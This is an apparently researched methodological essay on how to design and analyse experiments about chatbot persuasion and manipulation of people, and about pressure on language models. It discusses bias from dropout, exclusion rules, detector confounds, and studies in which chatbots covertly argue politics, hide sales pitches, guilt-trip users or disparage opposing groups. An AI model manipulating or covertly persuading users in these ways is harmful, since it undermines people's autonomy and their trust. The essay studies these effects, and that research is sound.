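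Montgomery and colleagues warn that researchers often can't put finite bounds on post-treatment bias without strong assumptions. When participants answer on a slider from 0 to 100, the effect at least has finite bounds, because no answer can fall outside that range.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about who leaves. One common method, Lee bounds, assumes that the manipulative chatbot may drive away people who would have stayed with the neutral one, but never the reverse. Everyone who finished the manipulative conversation would then have finished the neutral one too, but the neutral group may also include people whom the manipulative chatbot would have driven away. The researcher doesn't know which people these are, so she calculates the effect twice, once after removing the right number of people with the highest outcomes from the neutral group, and once after removing the same number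 with the lowest outcomes instead.

In the example, the extra people make up half the neutral group. If she removes the half who shifted most, the rest have an average shift of 0 and the effect is 10 − 0 = 10. If she removes the half who shifted least, the rest have an average shift of 10 and the effect is 10 − 10 = 0. The true effect is only just within these bounds of 0 to 10.

Real dropout is usually less extreme, but the bounds can still be too wide to help. Suppose 95% of people finish the neutral conversation and 85% finish the manipulative one. The researcher has to remove about 10.5% of the neutral finishers (10/95). If the finishers' shifts are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, removing them moves the neutral average by about 3 points in either direction, which is about as large as the 3-point content effect in the first four-cell table.

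The assumption can also fail. A chatbot that manipulates people when they say goodbye, like those in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, might keep some people who would have left a neutral chatbot, while its other tactics drive away others who would have stayed.

### Finding out who will talk before the conversations differ

Political campaigns have a more severe version of this problem, because most people never open the door to a canvasser. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives an example in which canvassers reach 20% of the people they try to visit. Comparing only those people with an unvisited control group would be unfair, since people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't. Comparing everyone the canvassers tried to visit with the whole control group avoids this, but an effect of 5 percentage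 points among the people reached shrinks to 1 point overall. Detecting that smaller effect takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if canvassers could reach everyone.

The solution is to visit the control group as well and talk about something unrelated. People decide whether to open the door before they know which message they will hear, so those who open it are alike on average in both groups. The researcher can leave out everyone else without introducing bias. To get 3,200 conversations, canvassers would have to try 16,000 doors. At the paper's example prices of $3 per visit and $5 per survey response, the study would cost about $64,000, assuming that everyone the canvassers reach also answers the survey. The design without these placebo visits would cost $520,000.

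In a chatbot study, the chatbot could spend the first two turns greeting the participant and asking what they think about the issue, in the same way for both groups. The software would assign the manipulative or neutral instructions only at the third turn. The researcher could exclude anyone who left before that, because the two chatbots had behaved identically until then. The control conversation could stay on the same topic, unlike the canvassers' unrelated appeal.

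This removes people who were never going to talk, which makes the comparison more precise. It doesn't correct for people who leave at turn 4 because of a guilt trip, and they have to stay in the analysis. The result applies only to people willing to have such a conversation.

Broockman and colleagues also recommend surveying participants before the treatment, with several questions about the outcome. This reduces noise and lets researchers check whether dropout differed between the groups. For example, calls on behalf of Hillary Clinton might make Donald Trump's supporters less willing to answer a later survey. If the people remaining in the two groups answered the first survey differently, dropout was probably unequal. Commercial databases and public records are a poor substitute for this survey. In one experiment that Broockman and colleagues cite, such data explained only 0.5% of the variation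 in people's answers about their presidential vote.

A first rating on the slider serves the same purpose in a chatbot study, but it can miss the differences that matter most. For example, the open-minded and resistant halves of the invented study could both have started at 50. Researchers could ask questions about open-mindedness before the conversation and compare people with similar scores, which avoids post-treatment bias because no chatbot has affected the answers. However, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that such questions may prime people to react differently to the treatment. For example, people who have just called themselves open-minded may feel obliged to change their rating.

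### Exclusion rules

Researchers also select conversations when they remove careless participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* excludes people who averaged fewer than 10 characters per message or less than 5 seconds per reply. Such rules remove people who click through a study for the money, but also people who answered "no" and "whatever" because the chatbot annoyed them.

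A rule that removes few people usually adds little bias. Suppose the true effect is zero and both groups shift by 5 points on average. If the rule removes 8% of the manipulative group and 2% of the neutral group, and none of those people had shifted, the averages become 5.4 and 5.1. The false effect is 0.3 points, much smaller than the one from comparing only 8-turn conversations.

Excluding people who became suspicious is far more likely to bias the comparison. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, this rule would have removed 29% of the people who discussed financial problems with an agent that had a list of tactics, and none of those whose agent was neutral. Suspicious people are presumably harder to persuade, so removing them would probably make the tactics look more effective than they were.

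The timing of a check therefore matters more than what it measures. For instance, the questionnaire check in *Talk2AI* removes people who gave the same answer to all 24 questions about their personality and their trust in language models. Participants answered these questions before each session, so no chatbot could have affected their answers in the first week. By the fourth week, they had talked to one three times, and someone bored by those conversations might well have stopped reading the questions.

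A researcher can get most of the benefit of a message-length rule by asking all participants to write a few sentences before assigning them to groups, for example about the last pair of headphones they bought, and excluding those who type nonsense. If she also wants to apply a rule to the conversations, she should write it down before collecting data, report how many people it removes from each group, and also publish the results with those people included.

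Some outcomes can be measured only for some people, which excludes the rest even without an explicit rule. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials got an email asking how to vote, from a sender with either a Latino name or a non-Latino white name. They answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The experimenters also compared how friendly the answers were, which they could do only for officials who replied. If officials who disliked Latino voters tended not to answer, those who replied to Latino names were friendlier to Latino voters than officials in general.

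Comparing how much people agree with a chatbot in their eighth message has the same problem, since only people who stayed for eight turns wrote one. A researcher could instead record whether each participant ever sent a message agreeing with the bot, and count people who left without doing so as a no. That outcome is defined for everyone. People who stay longer have more chances to agree, so it measures the total effect, including any effect through conversation length.

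### Pairing conversations that nobody assigned

Some researchers study conversations that took place outside experiments, such as those recorded in chat logs or on public forums. They can't rely on random assignment, so they look for pairs of conversations that are similar except in the feature of interest.

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used pairs of discussions between Wikipedia editors to study whether the first comment and its reply, both still polite, contain signs that the discussion will end in a personal attack. Subjects like politics and religion attract more attacks than others. A program could therefore predict attacks fairly well by recognising the subject, without learning anything about how people talk to each other.

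The researchers used software to find discussions that started politely and later seemed to turn hostile. They kept those in which all three human readers saw a personal attack in the last comment. They then paired each of these with a discussion that had stayed civil on the same talk page (where editors discuss a particular article). If several pairs were possible, they kept the one whose discussions were closest in time, and they discarded any discussion without a partner. This left 635 pairs, or 1,270 discussions, from 582 talk pages.

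The pairing removed differences in the article's subject and most differences in the page's regular visitors and the events of the day. It couldn't remove differences between the people in each discussion, who might be old enemies in one and strangers in the other. The disagreements could differ too, since editors of the same article may argue about punctuation or accuse each other of propaganda. The pairing also didn't control for the length of the discussions.

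Zhang and colleagues found that discussions that opened with hedged remarks, such as "it seems", tended to stay civil, while those that opened with forceful questions were more likely to end in an attack. People who read the openings of two discussions could pick the one that would turn nasty 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But irritable editors may both ask forceful questions and insult people later, in which case rewording the question would not prevent the insult.

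The pairs also make attacks look far more common than they are. Half of the discussions in the dataset end in an attack, although only about 1% of comments on Wikipedia are antisocial. If only 1% of discussions ended in an attack, a program that correctly classified 72% of each kind of discussion would be right in about one in forty of its warnings.

A study of manipulation in chat logs could use similar pairs. It might match a conversation in which the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty with one in which it didn't, using the same model, the same kind of request and the same number of turns before the guilt trip. The study should not require the same total length, because the guilt trip may have changed how long the user stayed.

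For the same reason, a researcher who pairs texts by embedding similarity should use only the part before the tactic appears. Matching whole transcripts would tend to pair guilt trips with other emotional messages, so the comparison would miss part of the effect under study. Even a careful match does not explain why the chatbot used the tactic on one user and not on the other.

### Tactics and outcomes in the DeepMind studies

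That question also affects comparisons within a randomised experiment. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the model, but not to individual tactics, which the model chose during the conversation. The researchers then correlated the presence of each tactic in a policy conversation with four outcomes, two for beliefs and two for behaviour.

People changed less in the model's direction when the model appealed to fear or guilt. Beliefs changed more when it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Akbulut and colleagues present these results as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. Eight tactics and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two would look significant by chance even if none of the tactics mattered.

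The correlations may also reflect how the model responds to people. If a participant says they don't care about farmers, the model may try to make them feel guilty. Guilt trips would then be most common with stubborn people and would seem not to work. Similarly, if a participant complains about journalists, the model may agree that the media can't be trusted, and that participant may already have been easy to win over.

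Length creates another problem. Without instructions to manipulate, the model used a tactic in 8.8% of its replies. If each reply has that chance independently, the probability that a conversation with k replies contains a tactic is

1 − (1 − 0.088)ᵏ.

This is 37% for five replies, the minimum in the study, and 60% for ten. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to contain a tactic even if the model never becomes any more manipulative. (In real conversations the tactics probably cluster, which would lower both percentages, but the longer conversations would still have more chances.)

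Now suppose the tactics have no effect, but people who stay for ten replies shift by 8 points and people who stay for five shift by 4. With 100 conversations of each length, the averages are:

| | Five replies | Ten replies | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a tactic | 37 | 60 | 6.5 |
| Conversations without one | 63 | 40 | 5.6 |

The tactics seem to add almost a point to the final rating. Selecting conversations of equal length isn't a good way to correct this estimate, because a tactic may change how long someone stays. A better method is to look for tactics only in the first five replies, which every participant received, and relate those to every participant's final rating.

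That equalises the number of chances, but the participants may still differ. Unequal length also can't fully explain the published pattern, because we would expect it to push the correlations for all the tactics in the same direction, and they went in different directions. The model's reactions to different people or real differences between the tactics could explain the pattern more easily.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having the software randomly allow or forbid appeals to guilt before each reply, whatever the participant had just said. Stubborn and agreeable people would then be equally likely to encounter one, and the researcher could compare their ratings after replies where the software allowed such appeals with their ratings after replies where it forbade them.

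### Detectors that respond to length or topic

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics. Its labels matched experts' labels 94.8% of the time on a test set of clear examples, but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, which consisted largely of borderline replies that an earlier version of the labelling model had flagged. The low figure partly reflects disagreement among people about what counts as manipulation, since the labelling model agreed slightly better with experts than ordinary human raters did.

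Errors like these accumulate over a conversation. In simulated policy conversations where the model was told only to help someone reach a decision, the labelling model still flagged 1.9% of replies. If the flags are independent, 9% of five-reply conversations and 17% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Longer conversations would therefore be counted as manipulative more often, even if every flag were a false alarm.

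Detectors can also learn the wrong feature. Suppose a team trains one on the headphone conversations, in which the steering assistant averages 90 words per message and the neutral one 30. If the conversations' averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 words in both groups, a rule that classifies every conversation averaging above 60 words as manipulative will be right 84% of the time. A detector could reach that score by learning only message length. It would then flag a thorough but honest assistant and miss a false deadline in a short message.

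The same can happen with topic if all the manipulative examples are about money and the honest ones are about films. A detector that works on one topic may also fail on another. Akbulut and colleagues restricted their analysis of tactics to policy conversations because they had validated the labelling model only on that subject.

Researchers can test what a detector has learned by training a second one on only the length and topic of each conversation. If the second does nearly as well as the first, the manipulative and non-manipulative examples differed too much in length and topic to show that the first can recognise manipulation. A more direct test uses pairs of conversations with the same topic and length, only one of which is manipulative. On these pairs, the score of a detector that relied entirely on length would fall from 84% to 50%, the same as guessing.

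## Field experiments and studies lasting weeks

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside an experiment, people use chatbots for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning dinner. A company that secretly wanted to change its users' politics would have to wait for them to mention politics, or raise the subject itself and risk discovery.

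Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the waiting strategy by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot covertly argued against the participant's initial view. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

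| Intervention | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

The open conversation's effect was about ten times the covert chatbot's when measured in standard deviations and about twenty times when measured in percentage points. Rounding exaggerates the second ratio, since any effect from 0.5 to 1.5 points would appear as 1.

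An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. By the usual formula, detecting it would take about 13,600 people per group, or 4,900 if attitudes before and after correlate at 0.8. Three equal groups would have had about 1,050 people each. That is still enough to rule out a large effect. With the same correlation and no dropout, the 95% interval would extend about 0.05 in each direction, so a true effect above 0.09 would be unlikely.

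### What an unmodified chatbot matches

Using an unmodified chatbot as the control matches many structural features without any effort from the researcher. Both groups see the same interface and use it when they want, for their own tasks. The two chatbots should behave the same way until the policy comes up.

The control group also accounts for anything else that changes opinions over eight weeks. If prices jump in week five, both groups read the same news. Comparing the groups also removes the effect of extreme answers' usual drift toward the middle, as long as the researcher scores both groups by how far each person moves from their starting view.

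Using an unmodified chatbot as the control can't match the amount of discussion about the policy. Suppose two users ask whether a tariff would make bicycles more expensive. The unmodified chatbot answers the first user in 60 words. The covert one writes the second user 150 words, including an argument against the tariff, and the user objects, so they exchange six more messages. The second user has spent longer on the subject and read more facts about it.

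Those differences come from the instruction to persuade, so the comparison measures the total effect. To measure the content effect, the researcher would need another group whose chatbot discusses the policy even-handedly and at similar length whenever it comes up.

Usage can also diverge between the groups over eight weeks. If the covert chatbot seems preachy, people may use another tool for their spreadsheets and see fewer of the chatbot's arguments. Researchers can check for this by comparing messages per week across the groups, but they should keep light users in the analysis, just as they should keep people who leave a conversation early.

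### Why covert persuasion had so little effect

The covert arguments may have been less persuasive than the open ones, or people may rarely have seen them. Assigned conversations, including the one in Kalla's third group, may also produce inflated effects.

The first two explanations are hard to separate because the average effect depends on both:

average effect = share of people who discussed the policy × average effect on those people.

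Several combinations would give the observed 0.034.

| Share who discussed the policy | Average effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 9.4% | 0.36 |

In the first row, the covert chatbot reached everyone but hardly persuaded them. In the last row, it was as persuasive as the open conversation but reached only about one person in eleven. The average effect can't show which row is closer to the truth.

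If the covert chatbot never raises the policy itself, the two chatbots behave identically until a participant first mentions it. Researchers can therefore use the chat logs to compare only the people who mentioned it at least once, applying the same search rule to both groups. Canvassing studies can similarly compare only the people who open the door. If a tenth of each group mentioned the policy, about 105 people per group would remain, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.23 standard deviations, assuming the same correlation of 0.8. The study would therefore probably detect an effect as large as the open conversation's. Selecting people who mentioned the policy five times would be a mistake, because the covert arguments may have affected how often they returned to it.

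Other experiments suggest that disguise does weaken persuasion. In the bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book when the model was told to conceal its persuasive intent, compared with 55.5% when participants got a warning and the books carried a label, and about 61% when the model had neither constraint. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In *Just the Facts*, people who were told that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 9.1 points, and the warning had no detectable effect.

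Having to hide a sales pitch therefore seems to reduce a chatbot's sales more than admitting to one does, perhaps because a hidden pitch can't be very forceful. But sales in the bookshop fell by only about a third, far from the tenfold gap in Kalla's experiment. If disguise halved the effect of a political conversation, from 0.36 to 0.18, an average of 0.034 would still mean that only about a fifth of the group had the equivalent of one such conversation.

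Forgetting may also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, while covert arguments could occur at any point during them. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded as much as effects did after a month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.15, still about four times the covert effect.

### Are laboratory effects inflated?

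Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In two earlier survey experiments with 19,145 people, Kalla and his coauthors had themselves found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

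The two findings are compatible if a chatbot can persuade people who stay for its whole argument, but few people choose to stay. The effect in a survey experiment would then be real but a poor predictor of what happens in ordinary use.

More damagingly, the survey effect may be partly an artefact, because some people change their answers to be agreeable. Kalla's third group came from the same pool as the covert group and considered the same kind of question, so easier issues or more persuadable recruits can't explain the gap. Its members had also used a chatbot for weeks, so novelty is an unlikely cause. But a researcher assigned them the final conversation, so politeness could account for some of the 21 points. If another group had finished its eight weeks with an assigned neutral conversation about the policy, the comparison would have shown how much of the shift comes from being asked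 to discuss it.

The best-supported conclusion is that a chatbot that waits for a political subject to come up and then argues covertly changes its users' views far less than an assigned conversation does. The average effects are much weaker evidence about how persuasive the covert arguments were when people read them.

To measure that directly, researchers could randomise the topic as well as the chatbot, borrowing the daily topic prompts from the 28-day study by Shi and colleagues. Half of each chatbot's users would be prompted to ask about the policy on, say, five of the days. Comparing the covert and unmodified chatbots among prompted users would measure the effect of covert arguments when people encounter them, and the same comparison among unprompted users would measure their effect in ordinary use. The prompts would make the conversations less natural, but only for half the participants.

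### Attention as the bottleneck

Several writers had predicted that low exposure would limit AI persuasion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint from May 2026, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI becomes widespread, which would make it hard to change public opinion for long. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

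Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the usual studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already volunteered their attention. He cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 170 to 340 long conversations.

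Those figures measure attention and don't show whether the people who replied changed their minds. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against AI persuasion because there was no control group, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. It also concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

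Persuasion can be economical even when exposure is low. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods.

The bottleneck also depends on the subject. Everyone who opens the headphone shop's assistant wants to talk about headphones, so a steering assistant has an opportunity to influence their choice in every conversation. Kalla's result is therefore a better guide to political persuasion through a general-purpose chatbot than to manipulation in shopping, where customers raise the subject themselves.

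### Personalised advice over five days

*Tailored to you* is less natural than Kalla's experiment because the researchers chose the topics, but it shows how a control prompt can go wrong in a multi-day study. Akbulut and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They analysed data from the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

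Beforehand, all participants answered a questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events. One group's chatbot received a summary of those answers, another group's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the control group's received no personal information.

Giving everyone the questionnaire was a good choice. It took a median of 26 minutes, so if only one group had filled it in, that group would also have spent much longer reflecting on its own life. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

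The prompts were less well matched, because both personalised chatbots had guidance on how to tailor their replies and the control chatbot did not. On the first day, the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, yet people were less inclined to take its advice than the control's, by 0.35 standard deviations. Personal information could not explain this gap, which was only slightly smaller than the gap of 0.41 for the chatbot with questionnaire answers.

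Most of the apparent effect of personalisation on the first day therefore occurred even when the chatbot knew nothing about the person. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in prompts may explain the gap. They also suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before building any rapport. That might explain the result for the questionnaire chatbot, but it would explain the memory chatbot's result only if the instructions made that chatbot act as though it already knew people.

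A closer control would have the same tailoring guidance and a summary of similar length containing general facts about the day's topic. The wording would need to be piloted, because a model told to personalise without any personal information might invent something or ask more questions.

Personalisation made little difference to most of the other outcomes. People's feeling of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. This rise did not differ significantly between the groups. Averaged over the sessions, closeness was 0.06 points higher with the questionnaire chatbot than with the control. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.32, so personalisation could have had a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the rise over five days. Without the control group, a company testing its personalised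 chatbot could easily have attributed the whole rise to personalisation.

The rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the memory chatbot than in the control group, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. After the study, people with the questionnaire chatbot were 0.30 points more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group was.

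Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes that all the groups shared to repeated exposure to the chatbot. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about personalisation, because every group talked to a chatbot about relationships every day. Participants' ratings may also have changed because they got used to the questions, or because thinking about their relationships for five days changed how they felt. A group that wrote about the same topics without a chatbot would help separate these explanations.

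### Change after the conversation ends

Opinions can also drift between a single conversation and a later survey. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers compared a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments with a neutral one, using the same participants for both. They calculated how far judgments moved as a proportion of the first rating. For the persuasive chatbot, they counted movement in its intended direction as positive.

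| | Right after the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| Neutral chatbot | −0.020 | 0.030 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 |

The difference between the persuasive and neutral scores hardly grew after the conversation ended. The score for the persuasive chatbot rose by 0.071, but the neutral score also rose, by 0.050. Without the neutral score, the first row would suggest that the persuasion nearly doubled in strength. The two-week comparison includes only about 45 people and is barely significant (p = 0.043), so it is modest evidence that the effect lasted and almost no evidence that it increased.

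## Experiments in which the language model is the target

A language model can also be the target of pressure or persuasion. Suppose the headphone shop's assistant correctly tells a shopper that the cheapest pair has no noise cancelling. The shopper disagrees five times, and the assistant finally says that the pair does have it. The objections may have changed its answer, but the conversation has also become longer, and the assistant might have made the same mistake after five exchanges about delivery times.

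In a hypothetical test, a shopping assistant answers correctly 95% of the time at the start of a conversation, 80% of the time after five exchanges about delivery, and 60% of the time after five objections from the shopper. Accuracy falls by 35 percentage points after the objections, but 15 of those points come from the longer conversation and only 20 from what the shopper said.

A researcher can replay the same conversation to a model with a single change, which she can't do with a person who remembers the first version. She still needs many conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

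Four controls deal with the effect of a longer history.

| Control | What it holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same information in one message | The task and the facts | Number of turns, total length, and the model's own earlier replies |
| The same number of neutral turns | Number of turns | Length of the messages, and how much the model has to keep track of |
| Neutral text of equal length | Number of turns and words | Everything the original text said, and how natural it looks |
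| Deletion of a comparable message | How much text the researcher removes, from which speaker and roughly where | How well the remaining messages fit together |

### One message or several

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the first two controls in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They gave eight models 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and tool use, either in one message or piece by piece over several. In one maths task, a user wants the price of four bags, which is $300. In some versions, the user suggests two bags instead, then either drops the idea, so the answer stays $300, or accepts it, so the answer becomes $150. In a neutral version, the user asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags without suggesting a change.

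| Version of the task | Correct, one message | Correct, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| With two neutral questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| With a change suggested and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| With a change suggested and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |

Splitting the original task over several messages, without changing the information, reduced accuracy by 36 percentage points, far more than any of the added exchanges did. Researchers who measure persuasion by comparing a model's answer to a single question with its answer at the end of a long conversation could mistake such a drop for an effect of persuasion.

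In the longer conversations, a rejected suggestion reduced accuracy by 8.1 points. The neutral questions alone reduced it by 4.4, so the content of the suggestion accounts for the remaining 3.6 (the figures are rounded).

A rejected suggestion also reduced accuracy by 7.5 points when everything was in one message, so it can cause mistakes without extra turns. But those messages were longer than the original ones, and none of the one-message versions included neutral text of the same length. Some of the drop could therefore come from the extra text.

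### When a neutral exchange is not neutral

The neutral questions have a problem that is not visible in the overall averages. The following figures are averages of the published results for the longer conversations across the eight models.

| Kind of task | No added exchange | Neutral questions | Rejected suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 64.1% | 62.0% | 53.0% |
| Database queries | 38.7% | 38.7% | 31.8% |
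| Tool use | 45.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Coding | 74.8% | 62.8% | 65.0% |

In maths and database queries, the neutral questions reduced accuracy only a little, and much less than the rejected suggestion did. In coding, the neutral questions reduced accuracy by 12 points, more than the rejected suggestion did. Claude Sonnet 5's coding accuracy fell from 88% to 58% with the neutral questions and to 81% with the rejected suggestion. Compared only with the neutral control, the rejected suggestion would seem to have improved its accuracy by 23 points.

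The coding questions concerned the name the program had to use, and it isn't clear why they were so disruptive. Reading the failed answers might show, for instance, whether the models started discussing the name and never returned to the program. A researcher can detect such problems by including a version with no added exchange, as Chen and colleagues did, and by trying several kinds of neutral exchange, which works like averaging over placebo texts.

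### Neutral text of equal length

A model also reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those replies matter, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and 627 tasks of six kinds. The tasks again came either in one message or in pieces. Every model did worse when the task came in pieces, by 13.7 points (Luna) to 22.4 points (the small open model Qwen3-14B) on a 0–100 scale, converted from the original 0–1 scores.

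The researchers then took completed conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1), from 55.0 to 57.7.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tool use and lowered them by 13.3 points on coding, perhaps because having a half-written program helps. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average, while the other four models gained.

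Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the conversation, which could have caused the improvement. Li and colleagues therefore made a second version in which they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the word count of the original reply. Before seeing any results from this version, they chose 300 conversations spread evenly across the models and kinds of task. They could compare all three versions for 264 of these.

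| Earlier replies | Change in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One neutral word each | +6.9 (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Neutral words, original length | +6.8 (2.7 to 11.0) |
| Difference between the two | −0.1 (−3.9 to 3.5) |

Almost all of the improvement remained when the lengths were equal. This is good evidence that shortening was not the only cause, but the last interval is wide enough that shortening could have contributed up to 3.9 of the 6.9 points.

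Matching length by word count is also only approximate, because models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li and colleagues counted chunks of text between spaces. A line of code without spaces counts as one word but may be twenty tokens, so the filler may have fewer tokens than the original.

### Repeated filler as a control

A reply consisting of the same word ninety times is a strange thing to find in a conversation. Let c be the effect of removing what the replies said, ℓ the effect of making the conversation shorter, and f the effect of adding the repeated filler instead. The short version measures c + ℓ and the long version measures c + f, so the difference between them is

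f − ℓ = −0.1.

If both effects are about zero, removing the content explains the whole gain. The result would be the same if both were about 3 points, but removing the content would then explain only about 4 of the 7 points. This could happen if models easily ignore a repeated word, so that ninety copies affect them about as much as one. The filler could also do harm, for example by making the model more likely to repeat itself, and so hide a benefit of the original length.

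Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filler is a highly regular pattern and claim only to have ruled out simple shortening as the full explanation. That claim seems right, but their control is weaker evidence about what ninety words of ordinary neutral text would do.

More natural filler also has problems. Replies of the right length from unrelated conversations, such as a paragraph about gardening, might confuse the model more than "Acknowledged" does. Replies that restate the user's last message repeat the requirements, which may help the model remember them. The most convincing design would use several kinds of filler and check whether they give similar results.

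In a persuasion experiment, the persuader's messages and the target's own replies could both contribute to a change of view, so it matters which of them the filler replaces. If the assistant half-concedes that the headphones "may reduce some noise", that reply stays in the conversation history and could make a full concession more likely. Replacing only the assistant's replies would test this, and replacing only the shopper's objections would test the effect of the pressure. In either case, the replay can't show how the other party would have reacted to the new messages.

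### Deleting a comparable message

Deletion avoids artificial filler. *TPBench* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) used deletion on conversations in which customers arrange things like hotels and train journeys, and change a detail along the way, such as the departure time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, read the conversation and had to state the current value of that detail.

The researchers deleted the message in which the customer made the change. As a control, they deleted an irrelevant message by the same speaker, choosing the one closest in length and position. They also deleted this message together with every other message that stated the new value, and compared this with deleting the same number of irrelevant messages by the same speakers. SGD and MultiWOZ are two existing collections of conversations.

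| What the researchers deleted | Correct, SGD | Correct, MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| The message with the change | 50.8% | 39.1% |
| One comparable irrelevant message | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| All messages with the new value | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| As many irrelevant messages | 64.8% | 81.1% |

The matched deletions hardly affected accuracy, so the large drops came from what the deleted messages contained. The model's mistakes fit this explanation. In MultiWOZ, it gave the old value in 6% of its answers when it had the full conversation and in 29% when the message that changed the value was deleted.

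A study of persuasion could use the same method to find which message changed a model's answer. For example, it could compare the effect of deleting the shopper's claim to be an audio engineer with the effect of deleting a harmless message of similar length. Later messages may refer to the deleted claim, so the control should be a message that others also refer to. Park and colleagues tested one small model on fairly simple questions, and other models may be more sensitive to the deletion of an irrelevant message.

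### Repeated pressure

Chen and colleagues also tested whether repeated suggestions reduce accuracy more than repeated neutral questions. In 372 of their tasks, they inserted up to four exchanges in which the user suggested a change and then rejected it, or up to four neutral clarifications. Across four models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points with four rejected suggestions and by 8.1 points with four clarifications. Without the neutral control, the suggestions would have appeared to lower accuracy by the full 20.8 points rather than by the 12.7-point difference.

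This design controls for repetition, but the user isn't trying to persuade the model of anything. Each rejected suggestion also introduced a new value, while the clarifications kept returning to the same one. The model therefore had more to keep track of with the rejected suggestions, and its errors there could come from confusing five numbers rather than from giving way to pressure.

In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to persuade another of a claim, either in a single message or in up to four. Of the claims, 961 were matters of opinion and 817 were false answers to factual questions. The target rated its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5 before the first message, after each later exchange, and at the end. The study had no neutral control for the extra turns in the longer conversations.

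Models generally changed their ratings more in longer conversations, and most of the change followed the first two messages. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o was relatively resistant to a single message but easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in longer conversations.

The target models' initial ratings were not perfectly stable. When the researchers asked each model for its opinion five more times, its most common answer matched its original rating for only 66% of the claims with GPT-4o and 16% with Llama 3.1 8B.

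This fluctuation matters because the conversation stopped as soon as the target reported complete agreement, and the researchers then asked for its final rating. Suppose a model's opinion never changes, but it has a 10% chance of reporting complete agreement whenever someone asks. After one persuasive message, 10% of conversations end in complete agreement. With four messages, the model has three chances to report it early and one more at the end. If its final rating always repeats an early report of complete agreement, 34% of conversations end that way (1 − 0.9⁴).

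The effect was surely not all fluctuation, since Bozdag and colleagues found that models usually chose actions consistent with their new ratings. But a neutral control would show how much of the difference between one message and four comes from repetition. In this control, the other model could ask the target to explain its view in more detail, without taking a side itself. The target could give its rating as often as in the persuasion condition, and the same stopping rule would apply.

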